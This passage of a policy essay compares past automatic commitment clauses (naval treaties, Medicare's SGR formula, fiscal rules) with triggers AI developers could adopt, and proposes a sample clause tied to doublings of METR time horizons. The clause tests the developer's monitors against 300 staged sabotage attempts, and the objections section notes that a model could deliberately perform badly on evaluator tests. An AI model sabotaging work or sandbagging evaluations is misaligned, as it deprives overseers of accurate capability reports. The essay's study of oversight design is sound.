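| OpenAI's Critical threshold | A model reaches Critical capability | OpenAI | Development continues | Tightens | Took effect in part in 2026 |
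| OpenAI's adjustment provision | A rival's weak safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards stay | Loosens | Apparently never used |

Governments used all three naval clauses, which let them loosen their own limits. Clauses that tighten have a more mixed record.

### Five explanations and their awkward cases

An outside measure makes a missed target hard to deny. An independent verifier checked Enel's figure, whereas OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close to AGI, and it has never had to make that judgment. But a reliable measure doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to act. Anyone can look up the oil price, yet the British government still left fuel duty frozen in 2015 when oil fell below the stabiliser's trigger.

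A stricter default seems to help more. The Swiss levy rose and the sanctions on Iran returned because stopping them would have taken a decision that opponents did not seek or could not get. Britain's 5-pence cut fits this explanation worst, because the higher rate was the default there too. Part of the difference is how many people must agree to an override. Enel would have had to persuade the holders of ten bonds, and Russia needed nine votes and no veto, but a Chancellor can usually count on Parliament to pass the Budget.

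Some clauses held because somebody stood to gain from them. Enel's bondholders earned more interest, chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs to sell, and Japan's most efficient manufacturers could win customers from the rest. British fuel duty is the hardest case to explain this way, because the Treasury's own minister cancelled increases that would have brought it revenue. Microsoft and OpenAI also each had a large stake in how the AGI clause worked, but they bargained it away when a fixed payment schedule suited them both.

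Switzerland returned most of its levy to the public and businesses, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol paid developing countries' extra costs. Enel paid its bondholders the full penalty without being compensated, but the penalty was small compared with the cost of meeting the target. Compensation may therefore matter only when the burden is large enough to provoke resistance.

The Montreal Protocol and Top Runner put competitors under similar requirements, so a company lost fewer customers when the rules tightened. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone because its rivals had not made one. But it also introduced ASL-3 safeguards when no common rule required its competitors to do the same. Those safeguards took computing power and staff time, but Anthropic could still sell the model.

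Clauses tended to hold when the people they burdened could not cancel them, and this accounts for more of the results than any of these five distinctions. Enel could not cancel its higher interest rate, Iran had no vote in the Security Council, and a Japanese manufacturer cannot set its own target. By contrast, Anthropic could rewrite its own promise and did so, and British Chancellors answer to the drivers who pay fuel duty. The Swiss government fits this pattern less well. It also answers, through Parliament, to people who pay the levy, but it let the increases go ahead.

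### A check: the Medicare formula of 1997

An explanation drawn from these clauses will fit most of them, so it needs testing on another case. Medicare, the American government's health insurance program for older people, pays doctors a set price for each of more than 7,000 services. The price list does not limit how many services they provide. In 1997 Congress added the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula that cut all the prices if total spending on doctors' services passed a target.

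The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* explains how the SGR worked. The spending target grew each year with doctors' fees, the number of patients, economic output per person and changes in the law. Officials kept running totals of target and actual spending from April 1996, so any overspend was carried forward until later cuts had recovered it. Each year they multiplied the old price by (1 + *m*)(1 + *a*), where *m* was the rise in the cost of running a practice and *a* was an adjustment for the gap between the totals. The adjustment was limited to between −7 and +3 percent. If costs rose by 2 percent and the adjustment was −7 percent, the new price was 1.02 × 0.93 times the old one, a cut of about 5 percent.

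By most of the explanations above, this clause should have held. Government officials did the measuring, prices fell unless Congress passed a law to prevent it, and every doctor faced the same percentage cut. The doctors could not cancel the formula themselves.

The first cut did take effect, in 2002. The economy had slowed, patients were using more services, and officials had found that they undercounted earlier spending by $4.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the cut at 4.8 percent. The American Medical Association, the main lobby for doctors, puts it at 5.4 percent in its *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*.

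Congress stopped the next cut, of 4.4 percent, in 2003. It had a good reason, because officials had set the targets for 1998 and 1999 too low and the law had not let them correct the error. Correcting it eliminated a $16.5 billion shortfall, and prices rose instead. But the shortfall soon returned, and Congress kept postponing the cuts without fixing the formula. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) counts 17 overrides between 2003 and 2014, including five that covered parts of 2010.

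| Cut due | Size | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | 4.5% | Raised prices by 1.5% |
| January 2007 | 5.0% | Froze prices for a year |
| January 2008 | 10.1% | Raised prices by 0.5% for six months |
| January 2010 | 21.2% | Froze prices for two months |
| January 2012 | 27.4% | Froze prices for two months |
| April 2015 | 21.2% | Repealed the formula |

The cuts grew partly because of how Congress postponed them. Under early overrides, the formula was to recover the extra spending later, through adjustments of at most 7 percent a year. From the 2007 freeze onward, each law instead required officials to calculate the next price as if the override had never happened. The 5 percent cut that Congress had blocked for 2007 returned in 2008 on top of a new 5.3 percent cut. Together they amounted to a cut of about 10 percent (0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90 of the old price).

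Each override looked cheap because forecasters had to assume that the promised later cut would happen. According to the American Medical Association, the 2007 freeze would have cost $27 billion over ten years, but the promise of a double cut the next year reduced the official estimate to about $3 billion. British forecasters also have to assume that planned fuel duty rises will happen. Each postponement also made the next cut larger, and so less likely to happen.

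Permanent repeal looked expensive for the same reason, until health spending slowed. The estimated cost of freezing prices for ten years fell from $273 billion in July 2012 to $117 billion in December 2013. According to an article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, the lower estimate made a bipartisan deal possible. The American Medical Association's *Medicare payment formula bites the dust* reports that the Senate voted 92 to 8 for repeal in April 2015, just before the 21 percent cut was due to take effect. The new law set most yearly price changes in advance.

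The formula may have saved money even while Congress was overriding it. Goldwein (2014), in *Setting Fiscal Priorities*, told a House committee that Congress had offset its overrides 98 percent of the time since 2004, generally with other health care savings. According to *The Path to $165 Billion of Savings*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, Congress paid for blocking the 10 percent cut in 2008 partly by limiting payments to rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, as its advisers had long recommended. Goldwein worked for this group, which campaigns for lower deficits. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, noting that Congress did not offset every override and that every law that overrode the formula also contained other new spending.

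The Medicare case is evidence that a clause can fail even when the people it penalises cannot cancel it. Doctors could not cancel the cuts themselves, but they persuaded the people who could. Few organised groups wanted the cuts enough to defend them. Patients would have paid slightly lower premiums, but they also risked losing their doctors. The formula also gave doctors little reason to change their behaviour, since one who ordered fewer tests faced the same cut as one who ordered more. Enel, by contrast, could at least influence whether it met its own target.

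### What research on budget rules has found

Economists have studied automatic limits on government budgets in many more countries. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 122 economies had at least one lasting numerical limit on debt, deficits, spending or revenue by the end of 2024. *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) puts average compliance at about 60 percent. The figure is approximate because some rules exclude certain spending or apply only at a future date.

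Compliance was poor even before the pandemic. Between 2009 and 2019, about 60 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of other economies exceeded their debt limits. Advanced economies complied better with their deficit limits, which only about 20 percent exceeded.

Many governments have added escape clauses, which suspend a rule during a war, deep recession or other emergency. Alonso and colleagues counted the clauses in use each year:

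| Year | Escape clauses in use |
|---|---|
| 2010–2019, yearly average | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 52 |
| 2021 | 48 |
| 2022 | 38 |
| 2023 | 36 |
| 2024 | 10 |

The clauses let governments spend quickly when the pandemic began, as intended. But many have no time limit, and few require the government to publish a plan for returning to the rule. The time limits that do exist average only 1.7 years, and 36 clauses were still in use in 2023. More than two-thirds of countries with budget rules changed them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets. Defenders of the 1936 naval treaty argued that flexible limits would last longer than rigid ones. Budget rules have become more flexible since 2000, but governments have not become better at keeping them.

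Most fiscal rules set a limit without requiring a particular response when a government exceeds it. About 40 percent of countries with fiscal rules now have a correction mechanism, up from 4 percent in 2000, but many of these mechanisms only require the government to produce a plan. *Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads* (Acalin, Martinez and Roch, 2025) identifies just six countries whose rules name the measures in advance. In Slovakia, for instance, public sector wages freeze when debt passes 53 percent of national income, and deeper spending cuts follow at 55 percent.

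They compared each of the six countries with a weighted mix of other countries whose borrowing costs had moved similarly before. A year after the rule passed, the extra interest investors demanded over a safe borrower's rate had fallen by a median of about 25 percent, or 0.75 percentage points. Investors therefore seem to have believed the rules, but this doesn't show that governments followed them. Armenia used its escape clause in 2020 and 2021. Its borrowing costs had also begun to fall before it approved its rule, and Costa Rica's later improvement coincided with help from the International Monetary Fund.

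The United States also has a law that sets the response in advance. If new legislation adds to the deficit overall, the president must order cuts across many programmes, with Medicare's limited to 4 percent (Congressional Research Service, *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*). Congress has never let the cuts happen, although exempting a law usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes (KFF, a health policy organisation, *House Reconciliation Bill Could Trigger $500 Billion in Mandatory Medicare Cuts*). In 2025 new laws would have triggered up to $200 billion of cuts (Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*), but that November Congress reset the running totals to zero (Lynch and Saturno, 2026). Requiring a large majority for an override does little to protect a commitment when both parties want to avoid the result.

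### How far the evidence goes

Governments that adopt budget rules are often already trying to borrow less. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined 30 studies and found no statistically significant restraining effect at the usual levels after adjusting for this selection and for journals' preference for positive results, although rules appeared to restrain governments before those adjustments. Consistent with this, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics found that budget balances before interest payments improve by 1.1 percent of national income in the three years before a government adopts a rule, then worsen by as much over the next two (cited by the investors' website Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

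The same selection probably affects the twenty clauses, because people more readily agree to automatic tightening when they expect it to cost little. Enel took its target from an existing business plan, and Top Runner's targets start from products already on sale. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. The clauses that held may therefore be weak evidence of what would happen if keeping one meant losing a market.

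The twenty clauses also come from only about ten separate settings. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote seven of the clauses between them, OpenAI agreed an eighth with Microsoft, three concern British fuel duty, and three come from two related naval treaties. Ten settings are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. The Swiss levy, for instance, combined a public measure, a stricter default, refunds and exemptions.

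It is also hard to know what would have happened without the clauses. Arakawa and Akimoto could compare Japanese air conditioners before, during and after each target, but few of the other cases allow such a comparison. A clause may have changed little even if it took effect, or changed behaviour even if governments overrode it, as Medicare's possibly did.

AI moves much faster than any of these fields. The Swiss levy took 14 years to reach its ceiling, and Congress spent 12 years postponing Medicare cuts before it repealed the formula. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. An AI commitment can therefore become much harder or easier to keep between revisions. Opponents of a public rule would have less time to organise against it than British hauliers had. The shorter time would do little to protect a company's voluntary policy, because the company can rewrite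 it without waiting for anyone to campaign.

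## Which triggers could AI developers adopt, and should they?

A developer that writes its own safety policy can also rewrite it, so a good trigger does not guarantee that a commitment will hold. The choice of trigger still matters, because even a sincere developer can fail to keep a commitment if nobody notices the triggering event in time or people disagree about whether it has happened.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests criteria for choosing capabilities as triggers. The capability should be one that could emerge fairly soon and do enormous damage, for example by creating a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. Safeguards against it should be expensive or slow to prepare, because a developer can adopt cheap ones straight away. The description should be precise enough for someone to design a test for the capability.

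### Eight candidate triggers

| Trigger | Who can observe it | How fast | How a developer could game it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Evaluators with access to the model | Weeks | Test weakly or withhold the best model | Fixed if the hardest tests are passed, otherwise a review |
| AI-driven acceleration of research | The developer, and evaluators who see its internal data | Months | Redefine normal progress | Review |
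| Loss of the ability to monitor models | The developer and evaluators inside it | Days | Use easy test cases | Fixed |
| Serious incident | The developer, then victims and regulators | Hours to months | Define "serious" narrowly | Fixed pause, then a review |
| A rival's better safeguard | Anyone, if the rival publishes it | Weeks | Call it worse or too expensive | Review with a deadline |
| Size of lead | Nobody reliably | Months | Claim that rivals are close | Review |
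| Revenue or number of users | Auditors and regulators | Months | Change what counts | Fixed spending on safety |
| New law or treaty | Everyone | At once | Lobby to delay it | Fixed |

Developers' frameworks already usually use measured capability as the trigger. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), wrote that developers have mostly argued that their models are safe because the models fail tests of dangerous skills, but that it is getting harder to write tests the models fail. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. One such test would check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If the model passes, there is no better test to wait for, so the developer should act as if the model has the dangerous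 capability.

Painter considers automated AI research an especially important trigger, because a company whose AI is improving itself cannot say what its next model will be unable to do. But outsiders can hardly observe it. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of released models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, and the acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic's threshold also depends on a forecast because, as Zinner notes, the trend must seem likely to produce still greater acceleration. Because this trigger requires so much interpretation, it is better suited to starting an outside review than to imposing a fixed delay.

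Failing monitors are a better trigger for a fixed response, because the developer should obviously stop running models it cannot monitor. An evaluator can test the monitors by staging bad behaviour and counting how often they catch it. Pretraining loss is quicker to measure but doesn't reflect the capabilities models gain from later training.

Serious incidents give clearer evidence than tests, but only after something has gone wrong. Regulators also take time to act. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 15 November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden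 State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A pause that depended on a regulator's findings would have come months late, so a pause should start when the company's own staff confirm the incident.

Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguard has no deadline. A stronger version would give the developer 90 days to adopt the safeguard or publish its reasons for refusing.

The size of a developer's lead is the worst trigger to adopt, because a developer that wanted to avoid a duty could always cite rumours of a rival's progress.

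Revenue and user numbers are much easier to check. The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes stricter rules on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, starting four months after the European Commission designates them. The retailer Zalando argued that only people who saw outside sellers' products should count, which would have kept it below the threshold, but lost in court in 2025. For AI, these figures show how many people a model could affect and how much safety work its developer can afford, but not whether the company has a dangerous model it has yet to release.

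A developer could promise to follow a new law from the day the legislature passes it, or to apply one country's rules everywhere. A promise to obey the law only once it is in force would add nothing to the law.

### Working with METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

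At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)). A review in November 2026 would cover models that can do three or four days' work, and the next yearly review would cover models that can do nearly seven weeks' work. A clause tied to each doubling would be triggered about three times between the two reviews.

Measuring such long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The table applies the same calculation to longer tasks.

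| Date, if the pace continues | Time horizon | Human work needed to time 50 tasks twice |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 2,700 hours |
| March 2027 | 54 hours | 5,400 hours |
| June 2027 | 108 hours | 10,800 hours |
| October 2027 | 216 hours | 21,600 hours |

The October figure is about 11 years of full-time work, so evaluators would have to guess how long many tasks take people. They already do this for some of the longest tasks.

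A trigger based on doublings of the time horizon is safer than one set at a fixed number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks affect the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. If an evaluator keeps the same method, such an error affects the starting figure and later readings alike, so it has little effect on the number of doublings. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

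Random errors do not cancel in this way. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. An interval that wide would also hide a modest lead, since a developer three months ahead of its rival would have a horizon only 1.8 times as long.

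Doublings in time horizon are not always equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose fairly steadily beyond 30 minutes, so the unevenness matters less for current models.

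The time horizon also leaves out much of a researcher's job. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A longer horizon is a good reason to run more tests but doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

### A sample clause

The clause below uses doublings to start a short wait and a test of the developer's monitoring.

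| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measure | An outside evaluator estimates the time horizon of the developer's most capable model, released or not, on tasks the developer has never seen. |
| Trigger | The estimate reaches twice the figure at signing. The clause applies again at each further doubling. |
| Outside judge | The evaluator alone decides whether the estimate meets the trigger, and publishes its decision within 14 days. The developer may redact evidence but cannot block the decision or dismiss the evaluator during its three-year term. |
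| Default | If 110 days pass without a published estimate, the response begins anyway. |
| Response | For 30 days, the developer does not use the model to improve later ones. The evaluator stages 300 attempts at sabotage under the developer's normal monitoring. If the monitors miss any, the wait continues until they catch all 300 in a new test. |
| Exit | The clause expires after three years. The developer may end the 30-day wait early if the evaluator confirms that an equally capable rival observes no similar wait. It must first tell the government and the public why, and must still pass the monitoring test. |
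| Changes | A change that weakens the clause takes effect six months after the developer publishes it. |

Suppose the horizon is 27 hours at signing and the evaluator reports 58 hours on 1 March 2027. The developer then stops using the model to build its successors. The developer also has to improve the monitors if they miss two of the 300 attempts, and it might pass a new test on 10 April. If it then refuses to let the evaluator test its next model, the response begins again on 19 June.

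A monitor that misses one attempt in 100 would pass the test only about 5 percent of the time. A monitor that misses one in 1,000 would pass 74 percent of the time, so the test could not rule out rare failures. The staged attempts might also be easier to catch than real ones.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a precedent for publishing a decision while withholding some of the evidence. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. The exit resembles one that Painter says METR included in its early proposals for such policies. Under that proposal, a developer that thought the risk from AI was already intolerable could continue, but it would alert the authorities, call for government intervention and be open with its staff and the public.

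### The case for automatic triggers

The argument for a clause like this one has five premises:

1. Future models could cause catastrophes that current safeguards would not prevent.
2. Someone can detect signs of the danger early enough to respond.
3. A developer will be more reluctant to slow down when the signs appear than it is now.
4. Writing down the response in advance makes it harder to back out.
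5. The commitment costs little if the danger never arrives.

Leading developers accept that the danger is real, and OpenAI has already classified one model as having Critical cybersecurity capability. It is less certain that developers can detect the danger early, because incidents may come too late, test results are noisy, and a model's abilities could jump before either gives a warning. Anthropic's record supports the premise that developers are reluctant to restrict themselves, since the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally as its models approached a trigger.

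The same record makes it doubtful that writing the response down helps much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem with promises between countries. A country has reason to keep a promise only if breaking it would do the country more harm than good, but the gains from powerful AI could be so large that damage to its reputation would seem trivial. Its leaders or their aims may also change. Companies face both problems. Still, Painter has seen written thresholds lead companies to hire more people for security and safety, because managers realise that missing safeguards could one day delay a product.

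The premise about cost is largely true for big companies, but preparing for a trigger still takes resources. One person told Painter that a company of 30 might have to move its entire staff to security work to meet the stricter standards.

Together these premises support fairly small automatic responses, such as extra tests and short waits. They give less support to a voluntary promise to stop development for years, because developers would be much more tempted to rewrite it.

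### Objections and replies

Developers may choose thresholds before anyone understands the danger. Anthropic did this in 2023 with autonomous replication, and later decided that the capability did not by itself justify stronger safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that companies published early thresholds without explaining how they chose them, but argues that thorough research could have taken years while AI kept advancing. A trigger at least doesn't depend on predicting when a capability will arrive. For example, a clause tied to doublings in time horizon would not have needed Cotra's 2026 forecasts. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, but METR's November figure, on a different set of tasks, was 27 hours.

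A developer will also be under pressure to redefine the trigger as it gets close. A six-month delay before weaker terms take effect would help. Horizons currently double about 1.7 times in six months, so the developer would have to announce the change well before knowing whether it needed it. But the delay would also keep a badly written clause in force for six months.

The ratchet effect gives developers a reason to hide capability, since a good result brings a new restriction. The problem is smaller for released models because companies like to advertise their high scores. An unreleased model gets no publicity, and its developer could avoid testing it thoroughly. The sample clause therefore covers internal models and takes effect if no estimate appears. The clause would still miss a model that deliberately performed badly on the evaluator's tests.

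Triggers can penalise careful developers. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so it may pause more often. A clause that treats missing tests as failures reduces this advantage for careless companies, but only for those that have adopted it.

False alarms are likely if benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80 percent success. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a benchmark trigger might take effect a year and a half before models reached the same level in practice, or earlier if practical ability is growing more slowly, as Naam argues.

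However, some dangerous tasks are more like benchmarks than ordinary office work. For example, an agent trying to break into a computer can easily tell whether it has succeeded. Waiting may also be worth the cost even if most alarms are false. Suppose a 30-day wait costs $2 billion and would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe if the alarm were real. The wait is worthwhile for society if more than one alarm in 50 is real. A developer that expects to pay for only part of the damage would want stronger evidence, which is a reason not to let it judge its own alarms.

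### What could bind a developer

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A clause in that framework therefore has legal force, even though the company wrote it voluntarily. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

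The penalty is small for the largest companies. Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's available funds at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the maximum for one violation would be less than a thousandth of one percent of that. The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. State officials must consider once a year whether to recommend new definitions of the models and companies the law covers, but models' time horizons could grow tenfold between reviews.

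New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state that has enacted such a law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in applying SB 53 will affect AI policy around the world. One such choice is how closely officials look at a company that weakens its framework just before a trigger takes effect.

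The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models whose training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can change this threshold as technology improves, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. If better methods tripled training efficiency each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2028, and models with it would escape the extra duties unless the Commission lowered the threshold. The Commission could also raise the threshold, so its power to review the rules doesn't guarantee that they will tighten. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, which is much harder to ignore than California's penalty.

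Ordinary shareholders have less influence. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the duty to balance interests, so a member of the public harmed by a broken safety promise cannot.

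A lender could charge more interest if a developer weakened its clause, but Enel's bonds suggest that lenders would set the penalty too low. Large customers, such as banks or government departments, might do better. They could demand a refund and the right to leave if the developer dropped the clause or ignored the outside judge, which would give them a reason to enforce it. But customers also want the newest models promptly, so they might agree to ignore a breach. The developer could instead deposit money with a trustee, who would give it to a named safety research group if the evaluator confirmed a breach. That group would have a strong reason to object to a weaker clause, and the developer could not simply take back the deposit.

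### Promises that take effect once enough rivals sign

A developer that fears losing ground can make its promise conditional on other companies joining. Treaties often work this way. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Paris Agreement required 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55 percent of global emissions.

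Suppose there are five leading developers. A company that waits before using a new model loses 3, but the lower risk of disaster is worth 1 to each of the five. If it waits alone, it is worse off by 2. If all five wait, each gains 5 and loses 3, so each is better off by 2. A company can therefore safely promise to wait if the promise takes effect only when all five have signed, and a company that refuses to sign gets 0 instead of 2.

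If four signatures were enough, the four signatories would each gain 1 and the company that stayed out would gain 4, so each company would hope to be the one that stayed out. Requiring all five to sign removes that temptation but gives each company a veto. The better choice depends on whether a holdout is likely to be a serious competitor. The signatories also have to decide in advance what happens if a sixth company catches up. Ending the promise at once would repeat the weakness of the naval treaties, while a 60-day review would give the newcomer a chance to sign.

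Anthropic wants waits of 60 to 90 days only if its competitors have to observe them too. It could turn that preference into a definite offer by promising to wait on that condition.

### Competition law

Such offers are legally risky in the United States because the Sherman Act prohibits rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but argue that doing so by agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions.

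*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's comment that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs must still prove that the companies agreed, because similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. A promise that takes effect when four named competitors sign would be much easier to describe as an agreement.

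Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to limit their pace. In 1978 an American engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself threatened safety. Joint standards for testing or security are easier to defend than a limit on pace, since they can improve a product without restricting how much companies develop.

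A developer can reduce the legal risk by choosing triggers that need no agreement, such as its own incidents, an outside evaluator's results or a safeguard that a rival has published. Companies that want a shared limit on the pace of development need a law that imposes it or exempts them from the Sherman Act. They can lobby for one together, because American courts protect joint appeals to government even when the law they seek would restrict competition.
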